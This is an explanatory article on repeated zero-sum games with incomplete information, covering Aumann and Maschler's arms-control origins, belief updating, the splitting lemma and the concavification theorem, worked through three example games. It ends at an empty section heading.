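# Repeated games with incomplete information and the cost of using private knowledge

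## What is a repeated game with incomplete information?

A repeated game with incomplete information is a mathematical model in which the same players meet many times and at least one of them does not know exactly which game they are playing. It is part of game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the version that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed in the 1960s, two players have opposed interests. One knows a fact that determines what each outcome is worth, the other knows only how likely that fact is, and both see every move. The informed player wants to profit from this knowledge, but using it may reveal the fact to the opponent, who can then take it into account in later rounds.

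*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) mentions two quite different situations with this structure: firms that compete without knowing each other's production costs, and a conflict in which one side may be able to understand the other's communications. In such a conflict, a commander who acts on every message he intercepts may win a few engagements and then find that the enemy has changed its codes.

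### The arms control project

The model came out of work on disarmament. In the early 1960s Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, and the mathematician Harold Kuhn set up Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton unrelated to the software of that name. The firm worked for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and from 1965 a group of its consultants studied the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. Aumann and Maschler belonged to the group, and Richard Stearns joined a little later.

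In Sergiu Hart's (2006) *An interview with Robert Aumann*, Aumann recalls that the idea arose when he and Maschler noticed that the same negotiations took place over and over, which suggested a repeated game. Aumann had published a paper on repeated games in 1959, but that earlier theory assumed that nothing was hidden from the players, and it focused on how a player's conduct today changes the way others treat him later. In the Geneva talks between the Americans and the Soviets, neither side knew how many weapons the other held. Any American proposal might change what the Soviets believed about the American arsenal, and so what they would do in later rounds. Aumann (1995) explains in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that each side also could not tell what a given agreement would be worth to it, because that depended on the other side's weapons and technology for making more.

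Secrecy had also come up in an earlier, smaller project for the agency, which began in 1964. In that project, Maschler studied the contest between an inspector and a party that may want to hide what it is doing (Hart 2005, *An Interview with Robert Aumann*, the fuller text of the conversation). John Harsanyi, another member of the Geneva group, was creating a general theory of games with incomplete information at the time. In a review of the 1995 book, Sylvain Sorin describes the new model as a union of Harsanyi's theory with the theory of repeated games.

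The results went to the agency in reports dated 1966 to 1968, and for many years hardly anyone else could get them. Hart remembers enthusiasts passing round bootleg mimeographed copies. Sorin came across the reports in 1978, while reading another paper, and could study three of them only after a colleague gave him copies. MIT Press published the work as a book in 1995. Aumann shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with Thomas Schelling. In *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described one of the reports' main questions as whether an informed player should take short-run gains and risk giving the information away, or conceal it to gain more later.

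The Geneva talks were more complicated than the basic model, because both sides had secrets and both presumably stood to gain from a treaty. Aumann and Maschler began with a secret on only one side and a strict conflict of interest. They added secrets on both sides in the next chapter of the book, and common interests only in the last.

### A game without secrets

It helps to start with a single game in which nobody hides anything. Two players each make one choice at the same moment. The first picks a row, Top or Bottom, and the second picks a column, Left or Right. A payoff table lists what the row player earns from each pair of choices:

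| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 5 |

If the column player pays these amounts to the row player, his gain equals her loss, so the game is zero-sum. Top against Left transfers 5 from her to him, and Top against Right transfers nothing.

If he always chooses Top, she will choose Right and he will earn 0. Always choosing Bottom also earns him 0, because she will choose Left. He does better by choosing at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move, such as 0.7 to Top and 0.3 to Bottom. He then earns an average of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 against Left and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 against Right. An opponent who knows these probabilities will choose Right, so he can guarantee himself only 1.5. Choosing each row with probability 0.5 earns him an average of 2.5 against either column, which is the most he can guarantee. She can hold him to that average by choosing Left and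 Right with equal probability, whatever he does.

The number 2.5 is the value of this game, the amount that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can hold him to. It is no accident that the two amounts coincide. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, write the general rule as

max_x min_y xAy = min_y max_x xAy

where A is the payoff table, x the row player's odds, y the column player's odds, and xAy the average payment that results. On the left-hand side he fixes his odds first and she replies in the way that hurts him most. On the right-hand side she goes first and he replies. The minimax theorem establishes that both sides are equal in every such game, so neither player loses anything by having to announce the odds in advance (announcing the move itself would be another matter). Renault describes the value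 as a fair price of admission: the row player should be willing to pay 2.5 for a turn at this table, and the column player should accept it.

### Adding the secret

A game has incomplete information when there are several possible payoff tables and at least one player does not know which one applies. The state determines which table applies. In the simplest case there are two states, and a coin toss before play could choose between them, with heads for state 1 and tails for state 2. The prior, p, is the probability of state 1 before play begins, which is 1/2 for a fair coin. Both players know p and the contents of both tables. The informed player, who chooses rows, then learns how the coin fell. The uninformed player, who chooses columns, learns only that her opponent now knows.

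In the n-round game described in *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011), the toss happens only once, and the players use the table it selects, called the stage game, in every round. In each round they choose at the same time, then see each other's choices. Nobody announces payoffs until the last round is over. The informed player can work his out before then because he knows the table and has seen the moves, but the uninformed player cannot.

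Without that last rule, the secret would often come out too soon for the game to be interesting, because players who saw the payments could quickly deduce the state from them, as Gilpin and Sandholm point out. The rule is also realistic in some cases. In Renault's example, traders bargain over units of an asset whose final value becomes known only at the end, so nobody can tell after a given trade how much he has made on it.

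The uninformed player uses the record of moves to update her belief, which is the probability she currently assigns to state 1. Her belief starts at the prior, which is 1/2 in this example. Suppose she knows that the informed player chooses Top in state 1 and never in state 2. Seeing Top then raises her belief to 1. If he instead chooses Top equally often in both states, seeing it doesn't change her belief.

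A strategy for a repeated game covers every round. Renault defines it as a rule, or program, that fixes the player's action in every case that may arise. If there are two states, two rounds, and two actions for each player, the informed player needs ten instructions. Five are for each state, with one for the first round and one for the second round after each of the four possible pairs of opening moves. The uninformed player needs only five in total because her choice cannot depend on the state. Any instruction may give odds for the two actions instead of choosing one.

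The score is the informed player's average payoff per round, so payoffs of 10, 0, 0 and 10 over four rounds give a score of 5. The value of the repeated game is the expected score, calculated before the coin toss, that he can guarantee and that his opponent can stop him from exceeding. Jacquemet and Koessler write it as v_n(p), where n is the number of rounds and p is the prior. Renault uses a stricter test for repeated games with no fixed end. A player can guarantee an amount if, for any positive margin of error, he has a single strategy that secures at least that amount minus the margin in every sufficiently long game, whatever the opponent does.

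### The no-revelation game

Jacquemet and Koessler built three small games of this kind for a laboratory experiment. In the no-revelation game the informed player's payoffs are:

| | State 1, Left | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In state 1 the informed player earns something only at Top/Left, and in state 2 only at Bottom/Right. The uninformed player gets 10 minus his payoff. Jacquemet and Koessler made the two payoffs add to 10 rather than zero so that each of their subjects would earn something. This does not affect the choice of strategy, because subtracting 5 from every payoff makes the sums zero and leaves each player's ranking of the outcomes unchanged. Renault discusses the same game with 1 in place of 10, as do Gilpin and Sandholm, and in their version every figure below is a tenth as large.

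If both players knew the state, she would choose Right in state 1 and Left in state 2, and he would earn nothing. If neither knew it, they would have to go by the average of the two tables. Top/Left and Bottom/Right would each be worth 10 half of the time and 0 the other half, which is 5 on average. This average table is the 5-and-0 table from the earlier example, which has a value of 2.5.

Now suppose that only the informed player knows the state and that the game lasts one round. In state 1 Top is never worse for him than Bottom and sometimes better, and in state 2 the reverse is true, so he plays Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. The other player doesn't know the state, so she has to pick the same column in both. If she picks Left, he wins 10 from her in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and if she picks Right, these amounts are swapped. Either way he averages 5, twice what he would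 earn if he didn't know the state either.

By the second round, she has seen him play Top or Bottom, and if he follows the state, she knows which table is in force. She then plays Right in every later round if he played Top, and Left if he played Bottom. The column she chooses contains only zeros in the true state, so he earns 0 in each of those rounds whichever row he plays, and his total stays at 5.

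He could also ignore what he knows and toss a fair coin in each round to choose between Top and Bottom. She then learns nothing about the state from his moves, so her belief stays at 1/2 and the players are in effect using the average table. He earns an average of 5 against Left in state 1 and against Right in state 2, and nothing otherwise. Averaged over the two states, he earns 2.5 in every round, whichever column she plays.

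| Rounds | Total, using the secret from the start | Average per round | Total, ignoring the secret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 50 | 2.5 |

The two plans yield the same total payoff over two rounds, and after that the player who acts as if he were ignorant pulls steadily ahead. If he knows which round is the last, he can do better still by using the secret then, because she can no longer respond. Apart from the scale of the payoffs, this is the first example that Aumann and Maschler analysed for the disarmament agency. The reprint of their report, Aumann (2025), *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, presents it as a case in which a player cannot benefit from his information in the long run.

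When Hart asked for the theory's big insight, Aumann said that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it", though he warned that any summary this short would mislead. A player can keep his information private by not using it, or he can use it and let his opponent learn it. In the no-revelation game, revealing it does him the most harm possible, because an opponent who knows the state can hold him to 0. With other payoff tables she can do him less harm, and Aumann and Maschler's main theorem gives the best long-run average payoff he can secure in each case.

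## Why does acting on a secret give it away?

The informed player can follow the state exactly, ignore it, or follow it loosely. Suppose that in the no-revelation game he plays his favoured row (Top in state 1, Bottom in state 2) with probability 3/4 and the other row with probability 1/4. Each move then gives his opponent evidence of the state, but not proof.

### Updating the belief

Suppose there are 80 games with a prior of 1/2, and everything happens exactly as often as its probability suggests. In 40 games the state is 1, and he opens with Top in 30 of them. In the other 40 the state is 2, and he opens with Top in 10. She sees Top 40 times, and in 30 of those games the state is 1, so after Top her belief that the state is 1 should be 3/4. By the same count, it should be 1/4 after Bottom.

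Bayes' rule does this for any numbers. Let p be her belief before the move, a the probability that he plays Top in state 1, and b the probability that he plays Top in state 2. The overall probability of Top is

q = pa + (1 − p)b

The probability that the state is 1 and he also plays Top is pa. It is also q times the probability of state 1 given Top, which is the number she wants. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, sets the two expressions equal, and dividing by q gives

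belief after Top = pa / q

For Bottom, 1 − a replaces a and 1 − q replaces q.

Over several rounds, the ratio between the probabilities of the two states is easier to follow. Seeing Top multiplies this ratio by a/b. In the example, Top is three times as likely in state 1 as in state 2, so it moves the ratio from 1:1 to 3:1. If he uses the same probabilities in a second round, another Top moves the ratio to 9:1, a belief of 9/10 in state 1, while Bottom returns it to 1:1. The ratio is certain to stay the same only if a = b, and then the state has no effect on his play. Renault calls this the dilemma of the informed player.

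The uninformed player learns nothing about the state from her own moves, because she chose them without knowing it. The probabilities with which the informed player chooses his moves may depend on what she did earlier, but once she knows those probabilities, only his moves are evidence about the state.

### Today's belief is the average of tomorrow's

Before he moves, she can work out what she might believe afterwards. In the example she expects to see Top half of the time and Bottom half of the time, so her next belief will average 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2, which is what she believes already. This is no accident of the numbers. Weighting each new belief by the probability of the move that leads to it gives

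q × (pa / q) + (1 − q) × (p(1 − a) / (1 − q)) = pa + p(1 − a) = p

A sequence with this property is a martingale. If she expected her belief to be higher tomorrow, she would already have reason to raise it today. The belief can still make large jumps, but a large jump in one direction must be either rare or balanced by the chance of a large jump in the other.

That average is the uninformed player's, taken over both states. The informed player knows the state, and given the state, her belief moves towards the truth on average. In state 1 he plays Top three times in four, so her belief that the state is 1 averages 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8 after the round. In state 2 it averages 3/8. Any other odds that she knows would also move her belief towards the truth on average or leave it unchanged, because the moves that raise her belief in state 1 are exactly the ones he makes more often in state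 1 than in state 2. He can still mislead her on a particular occasion, since her belief falls to 1/4 when the state is 1 and his lottery picks Bottom, but he cannot mislead her on average.

### The splitting lemma

His odds determine her beliefs, but Aumann and Maschler showed that he can also start from the beliefs he wants her to hold and work back to the odds. By their splitting lemma, he can produce any set of beliefs whose average is her present belief.

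To prove it, suppose he wants belief p₁ with probability w₁, belief p₂ with probability w₂, and so on. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of the beliefs is p. He assigns one move to each target belief and makes move i with probability

wᵢpᵢ / p in state 1, and wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p) in state 2

These are proper probabilities. In state 1 they add up to 1 because the wᵢpᵢ add up to p, and in state 2 they do so because the wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) add up to 1 − p. The overall probability of move i is wᵢpᵢ + wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = wᵢ, as he wanted. By Bayes' rule, her belief after move i is wᵢpᵢ divided by wᵢ, which is pᵢ. (If p is 0 or 1, there is nothing left to split.)

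For instance, suppose she believes the state is 1 with probability 1/2, and he wants to move that belief to either 0.9 or 0.4. The two new beliefs must average to 1/2, so 0.9 must occur with probability 0.2 and 0.4 with probability 0.8. If Top is the move that leads to 0.9, the formula has him play it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.36 in state 1 and 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.04 in state 2. She will rarely see Top, but when she does, she will be fairly sure that the state is 1.

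With two rows, he can produce only two beliefs in a single round. To produce more, he can use a short run of moves as a code, with three rounds giving eight possible messages. He can also split again later, starting from the belief the first split produced. Sorin writes in his review that the informed player can generate any martingale of beliefs. The lemma therefore lets him plan a path for her belief directly, checking only that the possible beliefs after each step average to the belief before it.

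### Use equals leakage

The updating rule shows that the belief moves when the informed player's probability of playing Top depends on the state. An observer who knows his strategy but not the state expects Top with probability q, while the actual probability is a in state 1 and b in state 2. The gap between the actual probability and q measures how far he is using the secret, and its expected size exactly equals the expected size of the movement in the observer's belief.

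With two states and two rows the proof takes a few lines. The definition of q gives a − q = (1 − p)(a − b) and b − q = −p(a − b). Averaged over the two states, the size of the gap is therefore

p(1 − p)|a − b| + (1 − p)p|a − b| = 2p(1 − p)|a − b|

For her belief, the jump after Top times the probability of Top is q(pa/q − p) = p(a − q) = p(1 − p)(a − b). Bottom contributes the same amount in the opposite direction, because the jumps must average to zero. Adding the two sizes gives 2p(1 − p)|a − b| again. In the example both quantities are 1/4, because his odds are always 1/4 away from the state-blind 1/2 and her belief always moves by 1/4.

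Renault proves the equality for any number of states and moves. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, derives it by comparing the actual joint probabilities of state and move with what they would be if the two were independent. The equality depends on her seeing his move, and can fail if her observation is noisy.

A player "uses" his knowledge here whenever his odds depend on the state, whether or not he profits from it. A player who chose Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2 would reveal everything and earn nothing. The equality does limit his profit, however. If he played the state-blind odds in both states, she could hold him to the non-revealing value u(p), the value of the average table at her current belief. His actual odds differ from those by the gap, so they can earn him at most u(p) plus the gap times a constant that depends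 on the size of the payoffs. In a round where her belief moves little on average, he can therefore earn only slightly more than u(p).

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) use the same idea in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, for games where the score need not be an average of payoffs. They show that once the belief is very likely to stay nearly constant, the informed player's strategy differs little from one that ignores the state.

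### A limit on the total movement

The belief cannot keep making large moves for ever, since it has to stay between 0 and 1. The precise limit applies to squared movements. Write p′ for the belief after a round. Because p′ averages to p, the expected value of (p′ − p)² is the expected value of p′² minus p². When one adds this up over many rounds, the terms in the middle cancel, and what remains is the expected square of the final belief minus the square of the prior. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the expected square of the final belief is at most its expected value, which is the prior. Hence, with p as the prior,

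expected sum of squared movements ≤ p − p² = p(1 − p)

If the uninformed player starts with a belief of 1/2, the expected sum of squared changes in that belief is at most 1/4, however long the game lasts. Revealing the state in one round moves the belief by 1/2, a squared change of 1/4, which reaches the limit.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 1/2 and zero when the state is known. They show that over any stretch of time, the expected sum of squared movements in belief equals the expected fall in this uncertainty. If the truth is always eventually revealed, the expected total is therefore exactly the initial p(1 − p). One of their examples uses the odds of the 3/4 plan for two rounds. The squared movement is 1/16 in the first round and averages 3/80 in the second, for an expected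 total of 1/10.

This is a limit on the average, and a single game can exceed it. If Top is followed by Bottom, the belief goes from 1/2 to 3/4 and back. The squared changes already add up to 1/8, yet she is as uncertain as she was at the start, so the limit on the average movement still to come is again 1/4. The limit also assumes that she updates correctly. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify.

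The total of the plain, unsquared movements, which corresponds to how much he uses the secret, has no such fixed limit. Suppose the belief starts at 1/2 and he moves it in steps of 0.05, up or down with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 1. On average, this takes 100 rounds and moves the belief by a total of 5, ten times as much as revealing the state at once, although both plans use up the same 1/4. He can therefore use the secret more in total by spreading its use over many rounds, but the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Since the average of some numbers squared is never less than the square of their average, the expected total movement over n rounds is at most √(n p(1 − p)). From a prior of 1/2, this limit is 5 over 100 rounds and 50 over 10,000, so the limit on average movement per round falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

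With more possible states, the secret is larger and the belief can change more. Neyman measures the secret's size by its entropy, the average of −log p over the states, where p is a state's probability. He shows that the expected movement in a round is at most the square root of twice the expected fall in entropy. Over n rounds with d states, the total expected movement of the probabilities is therefore at most √(2n log d), whereas the older limit was √(n(d − 1)). For a secret with 1,000 possible values, Neyman's limit is about 3.7√n and the older one about 31.6√n.

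### The price of one partial use

These results let us evaluate the 3/4 plan in the no-revelation game. In the first round, if she plays Left, he gets 10 when the state is 1 and he plays Top, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4. If she plays Right, he gets 10 when the state is 2 and he plays Bottom, which has the same probability. His expected payoff in that round is 3.75 whichever column she chooses, compared with 2.5 if he ignores the state.

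Now suppose he hides the state from then on. If he opened with Top, her belief is 3/4, and the average table pays 7.5 at Top/Left, 2.5 at Bottom/Right and nothing elsewhere. His best non-revealing strategy is to play Top with probability only 1/4, because she now has good reason to avoid Left. This earns him 7.5 × 1/4 = 1.875 against Left and 2.5 × 3/4 = 1.875 against Right. If he opened with Bottom, the numbers are the same with the rows and columns swapped. So he gains 1.25 once and loses 0.625 in every later round.

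| Rounds | Total, following the state exactly | Total, 3/4 plan once and then hiding | Total, hiding throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.625 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 9.375 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 39.375 | 50 |

The opening move uses 1/16 of squared movement, a quarter of the lifetime limit, and lowers his later earnings by a quarter. The two fractions match because the non-revealing value in this game, which Jacquemet and Koessler give as u(p) = 10p(1 − p), is ten times the remaining uncertainty. If he moves the belief by d instead of 1/4, he gains 5d once and loses 10d² in each later round. A smaller step therefore gains more relative to its loss per round. With d = 0.05 he gains 0.25 and loses 0.025 a round, so he breaks even after ten further rounds instead of two, but he still ends up behind if the game lasts longer than that.

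### Knowing the plan

Every belief in this section depends on the strong assumption that the uninformed player knows the informed player's strategy. She does not see the state or the result of his private lottery, but she knows the odds he uses in each state, a and b, which she needs to apply Bayes' rule.

If she is wrong about how his moves depend on the state, he can exploit her. Suppose she expects him to follow the state exactly. In state 2 he opens with Top, which earns him nothing in that round but convinces her that the state is 1. She then plays Right in every remaining round, and he plays Bottom and earns 10 each time. In state 1 he does the reverse. Over 20 rounds this bluff earns an average of 9.5 per round, compared with 2.5 for hiding the state. If she knew about the bluff, she would take Top as a sign of state 2 and play Left, and he would earn nothing.

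The assumption is safe for working out what he can guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold even if his opponent happens to choose the best reply to his strategy. Sorin notes that the minimax theorem also applies in a game of fixed length, so she must have some way to hold him to the value without knowing his strategy. She cannot find it by updating a belief about the state, because that would require knowing his odds. In the long-run game, Aumann and Maschler had her respond to the payoff each round would have given in each state, which she can work out from the moves alone. Castellon Koltun and colleagues show that with more general ways of scoring the game, there may be no single strategy that protects her to the same degree against every strategy he might use.

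## When should the informed player reveal everything, something or nothing?

In the no-revelation game, the informed player loses more than he gains by using the secret early if the game lasts long enough. That result depends on the game's payoffs, and with other payoffs he should play differently. Aumann and Maschler's original report, which Aumann reprints, also contains a case in which he should reveal everything he knows and one in which he should reveal part of it. The three cases can be distinguished by a single function of the uninformed player's belief.

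### The non-revealing value and its concavification

The non-revealing value, u(p), is the value of the average table at belief p, which weights the two payoff tables by p and 1 − p. In the no-revelation game, this table has 10p at Top/Left, 10(1 − p) at Bottom/Right and zeros elsewhere. If the informed player plays Top with probability 1 − p, he earns 10p(1 − p) against either column. His opponent can keep him from earning more by playing Left with probability 1 − p, so u(p) = 10p(1 − p). The graph of u is an arch that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 2.5 at p = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at p = 1.

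A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The arch is concave, but u can also have dips. The concavification of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is never below u. Its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u from one end to the other, resting on u at the high points and crossing the dips in straight lines.

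Renault gives the formula that connects this picture to the splitting of beliefs:

cav u(p) = the maximum of w₁u(p₁) + w₂u(p₂) + …

where the maximum is over all beliefs p₁, p₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … such that the weighted average of the beliefs is p. No concave function above u can be smaller than this maximum, because the value of a concave function at an average is never less than the average of its values. The maximum is itself concave, because splitting p and then splitting the results again is only a finer split of p. With two states, two beliefs are always enough.

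### The theorem

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is cav u(p) for every prior and any finite number of states, rows and columns. Each player can guarantee this value in the strict sense that applies to games with no fixed end, and the values of the n-round games converge to it as n grows.

According to Castellon Koltun and colleagues, Aumann and Maschler argued for studying such long games because players may not know how long their game will last, or may find it too cumbersome to take the length into account. A rule of thumb that does nearly as well as possible in all long games is useful to such players. They may also be unsure how much more they care about early rounds than late ones. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) considers weightings in which no round counts for more than an earlier one. He states, without giving the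 proof, that in these games a single strategy can be nearly optimal for every weighting in a set, provided the weightings are close enough together.

### How the informed player secures it

The informed player can guarantee at least cav u(p), which is his half of the theorem. The proof uses only the splitting lemma and the definition of u.

If he ignores the secret and plays the optimal odds for the average table at p in every round, he earns at least u(p) per round on average, whatever columns she chooses.

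To get more, he takes the beliefs p₁ and p₂ and the weights w₁ and w₂ that achieve the maximum in the formula. Before the first round, he privately draws one of two outcomes, using the state-dependent odds from the splitting lemma. Outcome 1 then has probability w₁, and given that outcome, state 1 has probability p₁. The same holds for outcome 2 with w₂ and p₂.

From then on he ignores the state and bases his play only on the outcome. After outcome 1, he plays the optimal odds for the average table at p₁ in every round, and after outcome 2, those for the table at p₂. Even if his opponent learned the outcome immediately, she would know only that state 1 has probability p₁ or p₂, and she would learn nothing more from his later moves. She therefore cannot hold him below u(p₁) after outcome 1 or u(p₂) after outcome 2. His expected payoff in each round is at least w₁u(p₁) + w₂u(p₂), which equals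 cav u(p).

He earns at least cav u(p) on average even if she knows his plan, misunderstands it or updates her beliefs badly, because the calculation uses only the true probabilities. This guarantee also holds in each round separately, so it applies to short games as well as long ones. However, it is an average over the states, so he may earn less in a particular state.

After the lottery, he plays as if he knew no more than an opponent who had seen its outcome. He could therefore get the same guarantee by making a suitably vague public announcement and then using only the information in it. Castellon Koltun and colleagues note that Aumann and Maschler's work influenced research on Bayesian persuasion, which studies what a sender should disclose to sway a receiver.

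The informed player cannot get more than cav u(p) in the long run. The uninformed player's belief can move only a limited amount in total, so it eventually almost stops moving. Once it has settled near some q, the informed player earns little more than u(q). The settled beliefs average to p, so the average of u over them is at most cav u(p).

### When to reveal nothing

In the no-revelation game, u is already concave, so cav u = u, and both equal 2.5 at p = 1/2. Any split of the prior lowers the informed player's guarantee, as the 3/4 plan did, so his best long-run plan is to ignore the state. The same reasoning applies at every other prior, though he plays the two rows with different probabilities.

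### When to reveal everything

Jacquemet and Koessler designed the full-revelation game with these payoffs for the informed player:

| | State 1, Left | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The uninformed player again gets 10 minus the informed player's payoff. As in the no-revelation game, the informed player does best with Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. But here an opponent who knows the state can lower his payoff by much less. She can pick the column that gives him 4 instead of 6, but she can't push him below 4 if he plays the right row.

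If the informed player ignores the state at p = 1/2, the average table has payoffs of 3 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row. Its value is 2.5, because half of the time he plays the row that gives him nothing. If he follows the state, he averages 5 in the first round whichever column the uninformed player chooses. She then knows the state, and he gets 4 in every later round.

The graph of u falls in a straight line from 4 at p = 0 to 2.4 at p = 2/5. It then rises to a peak of 2.5 at p = 1/2, drops back to 2.4 at p = 3/5, and climbs in a straight line to 4 at p = 1. A string stretched over this graph touches it only at the two ends, so cav u is a horizontal line at 4. The informed player reaches that line by revealing the state, which moves the belief to 0 or 1.

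Because of the hump, a small disclosure can mislead the informed player about whether to reveal more. If he moves the belief from 1/2 to 0.45 or 0.55 and then reveals nothing more, he can secure 2.475 per round, slightly less than if he had revealed nothing at all. He might conclude that he should keep quiet, although full disclosure would earn him 1.5 more per round than keeping quiet.

Revealing the state lowers the informed player's payoff in this game from 5 to 4. Renault discusses a simpler game in which revealing it doesn't hurt him. In that game, he loses 1 at Bottom/Right in the first state and at Top/Left in the second, and his payoff is 0 everywhere else. He never loses anything if he plays Top in the first state and Bottom in the second, and his opponent can't use what she learns. Jacquemet and Koessler chose payoffs that give the uninformed player a reason to act on the information.

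### When to reveal something

In the partial-revelation game, the uninformed player has a third column. The informed player's payoffs are:

| | State 1, Left | State 1, Center | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Center | State 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Bottom | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

She gets 9 minus his payoff. If she chooses Left or Center, his row makes no difference. Choosing Center is in effect a bet on state 1, and choosing Left is a bet on state 2. He gets 3 if her bet is correct and 9 if it is wrong. If she chooses Right, he gets 6 when his row matches the state (Top in state 1, Bottom in state 2) and 0 when it does not.

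Suppose the prior is 1/2. If the informed player follows the state, he averages 6 in the first round. The uninformed player then knows the state, so she bets correctly in every later round and he earns 3 per round. If he ignores the state, she plays Right, his row fits the state only half the time, and he again earns 3 per round.

He can do better by running one lottery at the start, with the odds of the 3/4 plan, and then playing the selected row in every round. If she sees Top, her belief is again 3/4, and her options cost her, on average:

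- 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 3 = 7.5 for Left
- 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 9 = 4.5 for Center
- 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 0 = 4.5 for Right

After Bottom, the losses from Left and Center swap. The informed player therefore earns at least 4.5 per round, 50% more than he would by revealing everything or nothing about the state.

At a belief of 3/4, she is too unsure of the state to bet on it safely with Center, and his row matches the state often enough that she also loses a lot with Right. For any belief q above 1/2, her expected loss is 9 − 6q from Center and 6q from Right, and she picks the smaller. Both losses equal 4.5 at q = 3/4. If he revealed more and moved her belief to 0.9, she would play Center and lose only 3.6. If he revealed less and moved it to 0.6, she would play Right and again lose only 3.6.

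The graph of u is shaped like the letter M. It rises from 3 at p = 0 to 4.5 at p = 1/4, falls to 3 at p = 1/2, rises again to 4.5 at p = 3/4 and falls to 3 at p = 1. The string follows the outer sides of the M and runs flat between the two peaks, so cav u is 4.5 everywhere between 1/4 and 3/4.

The plan works only if he runs the lottery once. If he ran it every round, she could count the moves and soon be almost certain of the state, and his payoff would fall towards 3.

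He must also be willing to follow the lottery. In state 1 it sometimes selects Bottom, which earns him 0 if she plays Right, whereas Top would earn him 6. If she always played Right, he would do better to choose his row according to the state, so she has reason to vary her play. Suppose she plays Right half of the time and bets on the state his row suggests the other half. In state 1, a run of Top then earns him 6 when she plays Right and 3 when she bets on the correct state, an average of 4.5. A run of Bottom earns him 0 when she plays Right and 9 when she bets on the wrong state, which also averages 4.5. He therefore has no reason to prefer one run to the other, and by symmetry the same is true in state 2.

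How much he should reveal also depends on the prior. If the prior probability of state 1 is 1/10, u and cav u are both 3.6, so he should hide the state. At a prior of 0.3, hiding earns 4.2, but he can earn 4.5 by moving the belief to 1/4 with probability 0.9 and to 3/4 with probability 0.1. In general, he should hide the state wherever u equals cav u, and elsewhere move the belief to the nearest points on either side where the two are equal.

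### Two costs that are easy to confuse

In the no-revelation game, the informed player earns 2.5 per round by hiding his information, when he could have earned 5, so he loses 2.5 per round by hiding. He would also lose 2.5 per round through exposure, since he would earn 0 instead of the 2.5 he gets by hiding. These are different losses that happen to be equal in this game.

The cost of hiding is the one-round value minus u(p). It compares his payoff from hiding with the most he could secure if the game lasted a single round. The cost of exposure is u(p) minus what he earns once his opponent knows the state. The values that Jacquemet and Koessler report for the three games at p = 1/2 give the following comparison:

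| | No-revelation | Full-revelation | Partial-revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round value | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Hiding, u(1/2) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| After full exposure | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Cost of hiding, per round | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cost of exposure, per round | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Long-run value, cav u(1/2) | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The amount the informed player gives up in one round by hiding doesn't determine whether he should hide in a long game. That amount is 2.5 in both the no-revelation game and the full-revelation game, yet he should hide in the first and reveal in the second. He can get the one-round value only once, because getting it reveals the state. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 2.5 by 20 rounds and conclude that hiding loses him 50, since no plan earns him the one-round value in every round.

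The cost of exposure, in contrast, recurs in every round after he has revealed the state. If a is the cost of hiding and b the cost of exposure, then over n rounds, following the state from the start earns him

a − (n − 1)b

more than hiding throughout. Over 20 rounds this comes to −45 in the no-revelation game, +31 in the full-revelation game and +3 in the partial-revelation game. When b is positive, the two plans break even after 1 + a/b rounds. That is two rounds in the no-revelation game, but if exposure cost him only 0.05 per round instead of 2.5, he could follow the state from the start and stay ahead for 50 rounds.

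This formula compares only the two extreme plans. In the partial-revelation game, their totals differ by 3 however long the game lasts. Over 20 rounds, hiding earns 60 and following the state earns 63, but the single lottery earns at least 90. To discover that the lottery is better, the informed player has to know u at beliefs between the prior and certainty.

### What being informed is worth

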